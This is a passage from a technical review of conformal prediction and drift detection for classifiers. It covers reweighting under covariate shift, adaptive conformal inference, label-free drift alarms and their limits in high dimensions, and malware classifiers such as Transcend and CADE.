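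The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the score of the new input paired with its true label is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%.

This 90% is an average over both inputs and calibration sets. Label coverage can be 100% on an easy half of the inputs and 80% on a hard half. With 99 calibration examples, label coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets. Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that about half of all calibration sets give less than the target. A higher target can compensate for this. For example, with 1,000 examples and no drift,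 a target of 93.9% gives at least 90% coverage for 95% of calibration sets.

### P-values and error ranking

Among inputs with the same predicted label, a higher nonconformity score never gives a higher p-value. The p-value therefore preserves the score's ranking of these inputs, apart from ties, so if a distance or margin score ranks errors badly, the p-value does too. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, note that any increasing transformation of the score leaves the p-values unchanged. Their method compares each input only with calibration examples of its predicted class. This can change the ranking of inputs from different classes, because the same distance may be ordinary in a diffuse class and extreme in a compact one.

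Low contrast between distances does not harm conformal p-values, because they depend only on the ranks of the distances and not on the size of the gaps. Irrelevant features still dilute a shift and make it harder to detect. In the earlier example with one of 10,000 features shifted by 5 standard deviations, a p-value threshold of 0.05 on the distance to the centre flags about 7% of the shifted inputs and 5% of the ordinary ones.

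Barbero and colleagues use the predicted label's p-value to reject malware predictions. They interpret a low value as a high probability that the app has drifted, which is too strong. If the classifier is accurate, about 5% of undrifted apps also have p-values of 0.05 or less. If 1% of apps have drifted and half of those have p-values that low, only about 9% of the apps rejected at this threshold have drifted.

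### How drift breaks the guarantee

After drift, the new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank. If the score is a distance in high dimensions, label coverage can fall drastically. Suppose each class has 10,000 independent standard normal features around its centre, and the nonconformity score is the distance to that centre. If every feature shifts by 0.22 standard deviations, a change that the distance detected almost perfectly in the earlier example, label coverage falls from 90% to about 2%.

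A linear margin score whose weights point in a random direction typically moves by only 0.22 standard deviations, so label coverage becomes about 86% or 93%, depending on whether the score rises or falls.

Three kinds of repair relax the assumption of exchangeability:

| Method | Drift it handles | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by density ratio | Input drift | The ratio of new to old input densities | Average label coverage on new inputs |
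| Higher weights for recent data | Any slow drift | Recent labels | A lower limit that depends on the amount of drift |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Any drift | The true label after each prediction | Label coverage averaged over a long period |

### Reweighting for input drift

Under input drift, old examples still show which labels go with which inputs, but they contain the wrong mix of inputs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects the mix by weighting each calibration example by $w(x)=p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two groups whose frequencies change. If 80% of the calibration photographs show daytime scenes and only half of the new ones do, each daytime photograph gets a weight of 0.625 and each night-time one a weight of 2.5.

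The threshold is then the weighted 90% quantile of the calibration scores. The new input is included too, with its weight and an infinite score, because its true score is unknown. If the ratio is exact, the prediction sets again contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with five features. The outcome is a number, so the prediction set is an interval. Artificial input drift reduced the label coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 82.2%, and the true weights restored it to 90.8%. The researchers also estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and using its odds as the ratio, which gave 91.0% coverage.

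Reweighting requires that any input that can occur now could also have occurred before, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) restates. A new app violates this condition if it uses a system function that no old app could have used, and no reweighting of old apps can then represent it.

### Loss of effective calibration data in high dimensions

Uneven weights reduce the amount of useful data. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

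$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

The effective sample size $\hat n$ is $n$ if all the weights are equal, and $n/2$ if half of them are zero and the rest are equal. In the aerofoil test, weighted conformal prediction varied from trial to trial about as much as ordinary conformal prediction with only $\hat n$ examples.

Suppose the features are independent and standard normal, and drift shifts each by $\delta$. For one feature, the weight is $e^{\delta x-\delta^2/2}$, which has a mean of 1 and a mean square of $e^{\delta^2}$ over the old data. The weights of independent features multiply, so the effective share of a large calibration set is $e^{-d\delta^2}$. With $\delta=0.1$, a shift too small to notice in any single feature, this is $e^{-0.01d}$:

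| $d$ | Effective share | Effective examples out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90,000 |
| 100 | 37% | 37,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045% | 4.5 |

The guarantee still holds at $d=1000$, but the prediction sets become useless. The weights average 1 over the old data, so 1,000 calibration weights add up to about 1,000, and typically less. A typical new input has a weight of $e^5$, or about 148, which is more than a tenth of the total. Since this weight is assigned to an infinite score, the 90% quantile is infinite and the set contains every possible label.

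The new input's own weight also distorts its p-values. The more typical an input is of the new data, the larger its weight and the higher the p-value of every label. Strongly drifted inputs can therefore look less unusual than they would without weighting, which makes them harder for an operator to find.

The loss of effective calibration data comes from the total size of the shift, not from distance concentration. If only one feature out of 10,000 shifts, by one standard deviation, the effective share of the calibration set is still 37%. A change in spread can have the same effect as a change in the mean. UBC's lecture notes *Monte Carlo methods* give an example in which a difference in spread makes the variance of the weights grow exponentially with $d$. If each of 100 normal features has a standard deviation 1.2 times as large in the old data as in the new, less than 1% of the calibration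 set remains effective.

Pournaderi proved that a better threshold rule cannot avoid this cost in general. For a large sample, the inverse of the effective share is $1+\chi^2$, where $\chi^2$ is the variance of the weights. For any rule that applies one threshold to all inputs, there are score distributions for which label coverage misses its target by an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1+\chi^2)\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

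The theorem assumes that the weights have an upper limit and that the calibration set is large enough. A few large weights don't by themselves lower the effective share much. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% to 1% of the population. Its members get weights of about 21, but the effective share is still 83%.

### Conformal prediction without an exact density ratio

The density ratio is rarely known, and Tibshirani and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They suggest using the ratio for a few variables that drive the drift, if these are known. For example, if the mix of ancestries changes and genetic measurements change only as a result, the ratio for ancestry is enough.

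*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes estimating the ratio as ill-posed in high dimensions and warns that estimation errors void the guarantee. Its method sets an upper limit on the ratio instead of estimating it, which is an option for someone who controls the system that causes the drift. Pournaderi's result on estimated ratios is less pessimistic, because errors in the weights affect label coverage only to the extent that they are related to the nonconformity score. In simulations with five features, logistic regression estimated the ratio well enough, but a more flexible kernel method did not.

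Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the ratio $r(x)$ at individual inputs. They learn a threshold $h(x)$ that varies with the input, by minimising

$$\operatorname{E}_{\text{old}}[\ell_\alpha(h,s)]+\lambda\left(\operatorname{E}_{\text{old}}[\beta^2h^2]-2\operatorname{E}_{\text{new}}[\beta h]\right)$$

The first term is a loss that is smallest at the 90% quantile of the scores when $\alpha=0.1$. The second term pulls $\beta h$ towards $r$, where $\beta$ is a learned scale and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. This second term comes from expanding $\operatorname{E}_{\text{old}}[(\beta h-r)^2]$. The only part that involves both $h$ and $r$ is $\operatorname{E}_{\text{old}}[r h]$, which equals $\operatorname{E}_{\text{new}}[h]$, an average over unlabelled new inputs. Joshi and colleagues prove that label coverage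 is close to the target if their family of threshold functions can approximate $r$.

They tested the method on microscope images of cells under 1,339 genetic treatments. Each of 14 laboratory experiments served in turn as the new data. Label coverage differed from 90% by an average of 5.4 percentage points for ordinary conformal prediction, 4.0 for reweighting by an estimated ratio and 1.6 for the new method. Reweighting removed only about a quarter of the error, although it used a network's learned features instead of raw pixels.

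### A bound on lost label coverage

Reweighting by inputs does not help under real drift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow any kind of drift and limit the damage in terms of its size. They give each calibration example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the new example a weight of 1. If the examples are independent,

$$\text{label coverage}\;\ge\;1-\alpha-2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{TV}_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

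Here $\mathrm{TV}_i$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of example $i$ and the new example, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

A natural choice is to multiply the weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, the bound is weak until enough new data arrive: the loss can still be as large as 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300. Reducing the weights faster shortens this period but leaves less data for setting the threshold.

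High dimension also weakens the bound, because small shifts in many features add up. If each feature shifts by 0.1 standard deviations, the total variation distance is 0.04 for one feature, 0.38 for 100 and 0.89 for 1,000. Twice 0.89 is more than 1, so with 1,000 features the bound guarantees no coverage if all the calibration data come from before the shift.

Barber and colleagues therefore proved a tighter version that compares the distributions of the nonconformity scores instead of the data. For a linear margin in a random direction, the same drift at $d=1000$ typically moves the score by only 0.1 standard deviations, so coverage falls by at most 8 points. Drift in features that the classifier ignores may not affect the score at all. But calculating the bound requires knowing how far the scores have moved, and Barber and colleagues leave open whether this can be learned from the data.

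They tested the weights on two simulations of real drift and on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. All three data sets have four features. The table gives label coverage, with the average width of the prediction interval in brackets:

| Data | Ordinary | Weighted threshold | Weighted threshold and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden changes | 83.5% (5.99) | 88.4% (6.83) | 90.6% (4.13) |
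| Gradual change | 83.8% (3.73) | 88.8% (4.29) | 90.7% (3.45) |
| Electricity | 85.2% (0.565) | 89.0% (0.606) | 89.3% (0.527) |

Shuffling the electricity records raised ordinary label coverage to 89.9%, which confirms that drift caused the loss of coverage. Weighting the threshold alone widened the intervals. Only refitting the model with more weight on recent data narrowed them, because it improved the predictions.

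With fixed weights, the p-value still falls as the nonconformity score rises, so the order of inputs within a predicted class does not change.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use feedback instead of estimating the drift. They replace the fixed error rate $\alpha$ in the threshold with a level $\alpha_t$ and update it after each prediction:

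$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

The error $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target error of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss. If drift raises the miss rate to 30% and keeps it there, $\alpha_t$ falls by 0.002 per prediction on average, from 0.1 to about 0.06 over 20 predictions. A lower $\alpha_t$ gives larger sets, which reduces the miss rate.

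The long-run guarantee needs no assumptions about the data. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the set contains every label, so misses stop and $\alpha_t$ rises again. As a result, $\alpha_t$ stays within $\gamma$ of the range from 0 to 1, and the average miss rate approaches the target over time. With $\alpha_1=0.1$ and a step of $\gamma=0.01$, the average miss rate over $T$ predictions is within $91/T$ of the target. This bound is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.9 after 10,000.

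Long-run average coverage can meet its target even if a period of many misses is followed by a period of needlessly large sets. It can also meet its target when individual predictions are uninformative. For example, a method that ignores the input and returns every label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage. At any given moment, $\alpha_t$ is the same for all inputs, so changing it does not improve the ranking of predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

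Gibbs and Candès tested the method with a step of 0.005 on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Over two-year windows, its label coverage stayed close to 90% for every stock, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They plot four stocks for which a fixed threshold clearly failed, so the plots exaggerate the typical benefit. They also predicted votes in about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 presidential election, ordering the counties by time zone. Label coverage dropped with the fixed threshold whenever the time zone changed, but stayed near 90% with the adaptive one.

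The adaptive method's coverage still depended on the choice of nonconformity score. In the stock test, Gibbs and Candès divided each prediction error by the predicted volatility, which kept the distribution of scores fairly stable. Without this step, coverage swung much further from 90%. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, a 2022 follow-up, gives bounds for shorter periods that do not require knowing the size of the drift in advance.

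Both tests assume that each true label arrives before the next prediction. If labels arrive 1,000 predictions late, $\alpha_t$ cannot adjust to new drift until 1,000 predictions have been made at the old level. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed labels as an open problem.

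## Drift alarms without labels: proofs and simulated streams

Adaptive conformal inference needs the true label after every prediction. Alarms that monitor only the inputs or the classifier's confidence need no labels, but they cannot detect real drift that leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged.

### Real drift with unchanged inputs

Suppose half of all payments come from group A and half from group B. A classifier labels every payment in A "legitimate" with confidence 0.9 and every payment in B "fraudulent" with confidence 0.8. Both confidences match the true frequencies, so accuracy is 85%. Then fraud rises in group A until only 40% of its payments are legitimate, and accuracy falls to 60%. If the payments look the same as before and the groups stay equal in size, half the confidences are still 0.9 and half are 0.8. An alarm that uses only the inputs or confidences therefore fires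 no more often than it would without drift.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a general version of this. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the distributions of a batch of inputs before and after the change. For any alarm computed from scores that depend only on the inputs,

$$\tfrac12\left(\text{detection rate}+1-\text{false alarm rate}\right)\;\le\;\tfrac12(1+\delta)$$

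For alarms that use the full inputs, $\delta$ is the largest possible difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Replacing the inputs with scores computed from them cannot increase this difference, so the same bound holds for alarms that use only the scores. If $\delta=0$, the alarm is no better than chance. If $\delta=0.2$, an alarm with a 5% false alarm rate can detect the drift at most 25% of the time. The bound also covers alarms that accumulate evidence over time, if $\delta$ refers to the whole sequence of inputs.

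Sanderink tested this on batches of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Combining the image scores across each batch detected image corruption with an AUROC of 0.955. When the labels changed but the images did not, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, because identical images have identical scores.

Even when the inputs do change, averaging scores over a batch can help less than it would if the scores were independent. If $N$ scores have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their mean is proportional to $1/N+(1-1/N)\rho$. With $\rho=0.2$, the average of 100 scores is about as precise as the average of five independent ones, and a larger batch hardly helps.

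### Detecting real drift with labels

Labels make real drift detectable in principle, but Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) conclude in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* that even with labels, no detector works for every stream. The survey by Hinder and colleagues treats input drift as statistical dependence between the inputs and their arrival time, and some tests can detect any such dependence, given enough data. Real drift is dependence between labels and time for a given input. This is much harder to test for, because exact inputs seldom recur, and two similar inputs may have different labels either because they differ slightly or because time has passed.

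They also prove that a model's error rate can stay constant under real drift. Their example has 16 points in a plane and a classifier whose boundary is a straight line. The points have $2^{16}=65{,}536$ possible labellings, but there are at most about 52,000 combinations of a line's predictions and a number of errors. At least two labellings must therefore share the same best line and the same number of errors. If the data switch from one of these labellings to the other, an alarm based on the error rate will not detect the change. But the errors fall on different points, so a confidence score that ranked the old errors well may rank the new ones badly. Conversely, a model that is too simple can make more errors when the inputs move to a new region, even though the labelling rule is the same.

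The usual drift alarms that use labels monitor the classifier's error rate. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), for example, records the lowest error rate so far and fires when the current rate is clearly above it. If the lowest rate was 10% over 1,000 predictions, the alarm fires at about 12%. KSWIN, another common alarm, compares recent errors with a sample of earlier ones.

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues tested these and other alarms on streams of six blocks with 250 points each. Between some blocks only the inputs changed, and at one boundary the labelling rule switched as well. The table gives F1 scores for detecting that switch. F1 combines the share of switches found with the share of alarms that were right, and a perfect alarm scores 1. SEA and STAGGER are artificial data sets.

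| Alarm | Electricity prices | Forest cover | Weather | SEA | STAGGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSWIN, on the errors of a rule learner | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| DDM, on the errors of nearest neighbours | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| ShapeDD, on the inputs alone | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

ShapeDD looks competitive without labels, but it could find the switch only because the inputs changed at the same moment. The researchers calculate that a perfect detector of input drift would score 0.33 here. The alarms that use labels scored badly mainly because they fired too often. A learner that resets after a false alarm throws away useful data, and on streams without drift, accuracy fell as resets became more frequent.

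### Loss of power in high dimensions

A detector of input drift usually compares a recent window of data with an older one. The kernel two-sample test does this with a similarity such as $k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/\gamma^2}$, where the bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It computes

$$\text{MMD}^2=\bar k_{\text{old,old}}+\bar k_{\text{new,new}}-2\,\bar k_{\text{old,new}}$$

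where each $\bar k$ is the average similarity between points from the two windows named. The result is large if points resemble their own window more than the other one. To find out how large it could be by chance, the test shuffles the points between the windows many times and recomputes it. The power of the test is the chance that it detects a real difference.

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues argue against a common belief that kernel and distance-based hypothesis tests work well in high dimensions in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014). They trace the belief partly to how people chose their simulations. When the mean of normal data shifts by $(1,0,\dots,0)$, power falls quickly as $d$ grows. Power falls very slowly for a shift of $(1,1,\dots,1)$, but the total shift then grows with every added feature.

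They propose that a fair comparison must keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions constant. This divergence measures how much evidence an average data point gives for one distribution over the other. For normal data with standard deviation 1 and a mean shift $\Delta$, it is $\|\Delta\|^2/2$. The first shift keeps it at 0.5, while the second raises it to $d/2$. With the usual bandwidth, which is the median distance between points, the fair shift gives

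$$\text{MMD}^2\approx\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{e\,(d+2)}$$

For a shift of length 1, $\text{MMD}^2$ is about 0.03 at $d=10$ and 0.0004 at $d=1000$. As it shrinks, it becomes harder to distinguish from zero, even though the error in estimating it has an upper limit that does not depend on $d$. That limit had encouraged the belief that dimension does no harm.

*Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) shows that the kernel test is not unusually weak. Against shifts in the mean, it proves that kernel and distance tests have the same power as tests designed specifically for high-dimensional means. The loss can therefore be illustrated with a simpler test, based on the distance between the averages of the two windows. The table assumes 100 points per window, independent normal features with known variance, and a false alarm rate of 5%:

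| Features | Power, shift of 1 standard deviation in one feature | Power, shift of 0.1 in every feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 99% | 27% |
| 100 | 91% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 30% | above 99% |
| 10,000 | 10% | above 99% |

This is the same dilution that affects distance scores for single inputs.

The fair comparison is a way to judge tests and does not predict how drift will behave. When an operator adds sensors to a machine, a fault may affect one of them or all of them, and the best test depends on which. A test that compares each feature's average separately, with a stricter threshold to allow for 10,000 comparisons, detects the shift in one feature 99% of the time but the shift in every feature only about 44% of the time. Testing features separately also misses any drift that changes only the correlations between them.

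### Reducing the dimension first

Several detectors compress the data before comparing windows. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, describe two proposals based on principal component analysis, one that monitors the directions with the least variance and one that monitors those with the most. Either choice can be right, because a shift of fixed size stands out most in the low-variance directions, as with the Mahalanobis score, but monitoring only these misses drift along the high-variance directions.

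Another approach trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does better than chance on held-out data, the inputs have drifted. D3, a detector of this type, uses logistic regression and measures success by AUROC. The choice of classifier determines which drift the method can detect. Logistic regression on the raw features, for instance, cannot detect a change in spread that leaves the mean the same. Hinder and colleagues report in their survey that many classifiers that are more flexible can detect any input drift, given enough data.

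Detectors can also compress the data with an autoencoder and treat a rise in its reconstruction error as a sign of drift. The survey warns that an autoencoder may reconstruct drifted inputs just as well, so this error can miss drift. *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding* (2021) cites detectors that compare the internal features of a classifier instead. Feature collapse can make these detectors miss drift, but it can also prevent false alarms about changes that do not matter for the label. The paper aims to detect only input changes that affect the classification, which it calls "real drift". Under the definitions used here, these changes are harmful input drift, and the method cannot detect a change in the labelling rule alone.

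ShapeDD keeps the kernel test but runs it less often. It slides two adjacent windows along the stream and computes $\text{MMD}^2$ between them. A sudden change produces a bump of known shape, which rises as the change enters the newer window and falls as it passes into the older one. ShapeDD runs the full test only where this shape appears. Gradual changes, or several in quick succession, do not produce this shape.

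### Margin density

Margin Density Drift Detection, by Sethi and Kantardzic, monitors the share of inputs close to the decision boundary, which requires no labels. For a support vector machine, these are the inputs with $|w\cdot x+b|\le 1$. For an ensemble of decision trees, they are the inputs on which the two classes' average probabilities differ by at most 0.5. The method estimates the normal share by cross-validation on the training data and raises an alarm when a moving average of the share differs from the normal share by more than two standard deviations. After each alarm, it requests a batch of labels and retrains the classifier only if accuracy has dropped.

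The method relies on classifiers that spread their weight over many features. Suppose ten features each contribute 0.4 to the score of a typical input, for a total of 4. If drift reverses four of them, the score falls to 0.8 and the input is inside the margin. If drift reverses all ten, the score is −4. The classifier then predicts the wrong label, but the input is as far from the boundary as before, so the share of inputs in the margin does not change.

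Sethi and Kantardzic demonstrated this failure, among other cases, on two-dimensional data. The table gives the changes they measured for a support vector machine. The last column is a histogram distance, which compares each feature's distribution before and after the drift and does not use the classifier.

| Drift | Error rate | Margin density | Histogram distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, across the boundary | +0.19 | +0.43 | 0.33 |
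| Away from the boundary | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Towards the boundary | +0.05 | +0.42 | 0.58 |
| All features at once | +0.50 | −0.05 | 0.69 |

Margin density correctly did not flag the harmless drift in the second row, but it missed the most damaging drift, in the last row. The paper describes such drift as rare in practice and recommends a separate detector for it. In another case, the error rate rose by 0.41 while margin density fell by 0.72, so an alarm triggered only by rising uncertainty would have missed the drift.

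Next they took six public data sets with 12 to 166 features and changed the data halfway through by swapping the values of certain features within one class. In one version they swapped the most informative quarter of the features, and in the other the least informative quarter. Margin density and the histogram distance both detected every harmful change, and the retrained classifiers had almost the same average accuracy, about 92%, compared with 77% without updates. But over both versions, margin density raised one false alarm and the histogram distance raised 18.

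The researchers also used four security data sets with drift of unknown timing. The table gives accuracy, with the share of the stream that needed labels in brackets:

| Data | Features | No updates | Margin density | Histogram distance | Error tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 499 | 57.5% (0%) | 87.3% (19%) | 80.7% (19%) | 90.6% (100%) |
| SpamAssassin | 499 | 67.0% (0%) | 92.8% (13%) | 92.6% (22%) | 92.8% (100%) |
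| Phishing | 46 | 86.9% (0%) | 91.7% (5%) | 92.8% (21%) | 92.9% (100%) |
| Network intrusion | 122 | 79.6% (0%) | 89.4% (8%) | 87.2% (16%) | 90.1% (100%) |

Margin density came within about three percentage points of the fully labelled alarm on every data set. Its advantage over the histogram distance was smaller where drift was frequent. On forest cover data, the support vector machine version was 71.3% accurate with 18 alarms, while the histogram distance was 74.9% accurate with 25. Margin density also failed to raise any alarms on the phishing data when the classifier was a logistic regression trained to use few features, because that classifier had no redundant features that could give conflicting evidence.

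Average uncertainty is more sensitive than margin density and works with any classifier that gives probabilities, including a neural network. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated data with 20 features, 15 of them relevant, and let the features drift one after another. Average uncertainty changed after one relevant feature had drifted, margin density changed after six, and the error rate rose after seven. They count the earlier signals as false alarms because the classifier was still accurate, but an operator who wanted time to collect labels before accuracy fell might prefer the earlier warning.

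Sethi and Kantardzic write that margin density can track changes in $p(y\mid x)$ without labels. This works only when the inputs change too. Their simulations always meet this condition because they create drift by swapping features within a class, which changes the inputs.

### The Prediction Uncertainty Index

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, propose an alarm that can detect drift while the error rate is constant. Their index for a prediction is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the index rises from 0.1 to 0.4, although the prediction is still correct. Operators without labels cannot use the index because computing it requires the true label.

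The detector divides recent data into an older and a newer part and makes a histogram of the index for each. It puts all wrong predictions in one bin and divides the correct ones among the others. A chi-square test then compares the two histograms. Lu and colleagues prove that identical histograms imply equal error rates, but that the converse does not hold. This follows almost directly from the design, since the share of predictions in the bin for wrong predictions is the error rate.

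With finite samples, the index can be less sensitive than the error rate, contrary to their conclusion that it is always at least as sensitive. A test for changes in many bins has less power to detect a change in just one. Suppose the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the correct predictions keep the same relative distribution, and each part has 500 predictions. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a test of the error rate alone detects the rise about 67% of the time, while a chi-square test with five bins for correct predictions and one for errors detects it about 41% of the time. The method also tries every possible dividing point and uses the smallest p-value without correcting for the number of tests, so its overall false alarm rate exceeds the threshold.

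The experiments measured the accuracy of classifiers retrained after each alarm, not how often the alarms were correct or how early they came. A neural network that also learned continuously reached 74.9% accuracy on electricity prices with the best version of the new detector, compared with 72.3% with the best of seven older detectors. On airline delays, the figures were 63.4% and 63.0%. The new detector did worse than the best older one when paired with a simple probabilistic classifier that trained only at the start and after alarms. On electricity prices, that classifier's accuracy was 59% to 63% with the new detector and 70% with the best older one.

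One of their tests comes close to pure real drift. The inputs are CIFAR-10 images, and the label is whether a simulated user is interested in the object shown. The user's interests change over time, for example from planes to horses, but the images still come from the same ten classes, so an alarm without labels would have had no signal to use. The new detector led to higher accuracy than the other alarms that use labels.

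### Learners that abstain

A stream learner that keeps updating can abstain when uncertain instead of raising an alarm. Its confidence depends on recent labels as well as the input, so it can respond to real drift, but only after a delay. Sanderink therefore applies the detection limit to a score that stays fixed between updates.

Suppose a nearest-neighbour learner stores the latest 1,000 labelled points and abstains if fewer than 80% of an input's neighbours agree. The labelling rule then reverses in one region, where each input's neighbours are a representative mixture of old and new points. After 100 new labels, about 90% of the neighbours in that region still have the old label, so the learner confidently gives the wrong answer. It starts to abstain after about 200 labels and becomes confident in the new rule after about 800. A window of 100 points would shorten these delays tenfold,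 but would make votes noisier even without drift. Forests that gradually replace old trees have the same problem, because the old trees still agree with one another until enough new ones are added.

### What simulated streams leave out

In most simulations, drift occurs suddenly at a time the researchers choose, and labels are available as soon as an alarm is raised. Drift in practice can be slow or periodic. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, show that common detectors miss the drift in some streams. This can happen simply because a pattern repeats. If the data differ between weekdays and weekends and every window covers exactly one week, all the windows contain the same mixture, so comparing them does not reveal the drift.

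Simulations also tend to change the inputs and the labelling rule together, which favours alarms without labels. Sanderink used historical market data, where one can change without the other. The model ranked up to 100 US stocks related to artificial intelligence by their expected return over the next 20 trading days. Uncertainty scores for individual stocks predicted which rankings would be wrong, but when combined across stocks, they separated the model's good days from its bad ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55. An index based mainly on how past rankings had turned out reached 0.72, even though each outcome took 20 trading days to arrive. Checking the rankings against returns from only part of that period warned of certain breakdowns a median of 25 trading days earlier.

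Better detection did not lead to better trading results. A rule that stopped trading when the index was low had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 1.88, compared with 2.73 for trading every day. The rule reduced the largest loss during crises only from 7.4% to 6.7% and kept the model out of the market on almost half of all days.

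## Malware classifiers tested over several years

Malware provides the most detailed record of classifier confidence under natural drift, because samples are plentiful and dated, and both malicious and ordinary software keep changing. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark, covers 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. The apps come from the AndroZoo archive, which supplies a submission date for each.

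The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs on a file. *McNdroid* counts an app as benign if no program flags it and as malware if at least four do. Antivirus verdicts can change over time, so some apparent classifier errors in these studies may be errors in the labels.

Most of the Android classifiers below use the binary features of Drebin, a detector built on a linear support vector machine. An app contains only a few of the thousands of items these features record, so most of its feature values are zero.

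In realistic samples about one app in ten is malware, and a classifier that called every app benign would be 90% accurate. Researchers therefore report

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of malicious apps that the classifier catches, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of malicious apps it misses. Correctly labelled benign apps do not enter the formula.

Malware classifiers face both input drift and real drift. As an example of real drift, Barbero and colleagues describe a new malware family whose features look exactly like those of benign apps, so the correct label for those features changes. They note that it is extremely difficult to tell how much of the error each kind causes, and the studies below do not separate the two.

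### Transcend and Transcendent

*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) introduced a system that rejects a prediction when its credibility, the conformal p-value of the predicted label, is too low. For a linear classifier, an app counts as unusual if it lies close to the decision boundary, so its credibility is the rank of its margin among apps of the predicted class.

The original method retrains the classifier once for every training example, which Barbero and colleagues estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their revision, Transcendent, offers versions that need less computation. The inductive version sets aside one part of the training data for calibration. The cross-conformal version divides the data into folds, trains one classifier per fold on the remaining data, and accepts a prediction by majority vote.

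The 2017 test simulated drift by combining two app collections, Drebin and Marvin. Barbero and colleagues found that the training and test malware differed more than three times as much in that test as in apps that had drifted naturally. This larger difference would have made the drifted apps in the 2017 test easier to spot.

For their own test they trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and ran it on the following 48 months without retraining. They chose the rejection thresholds on labelled data from 2014. The table gives F1 averaged over the test months:

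| Version | Rejection by | F1, all predictions | F1, accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | credibility | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Inductive | class probability | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Cross-conformal | credibility | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Cross-conformal | class probability | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The thresholds were meant to reject at most 15% of apps, or about 20 a day. Rejections grew over the years and averaged 26 a day.

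Credibility helped far more than class probability. With a single calibration set, credibility ranks apps with the same predicted label in the same order as the margin does, and a linear classifier's probabilities normally do too, so most of the difference in the inductive rows probably comes from where the thresholds fell for each label rather than from better ranking. On PDF files collected over five weeks, where drift was slight, thresholds on class probability worked much better than they had on the Android apps.

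Barbero and colleagues report that the classifier's F1 was zero on the apps that the inductive version rejected, and conclude that it would have mislabelled all of them. But an F1 of zero shows only that the classifier detected no malware among the rejected apps. It could still have labelled any number of benign apps correctly.

### CADE

Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, proposed a distance score in 2021 with distance concentration explicitly in mind. They argue that distances lose their effectiveness when data are sparse and high-dimensional, so their system first learns a space with few dimensions. An autoencoder compresses each app, and training adds a contrastive loss for every pair of apps $i$ and $j$:

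$$(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2+y_{ij}\,\max(0,\,m-d_{ij})^2$$

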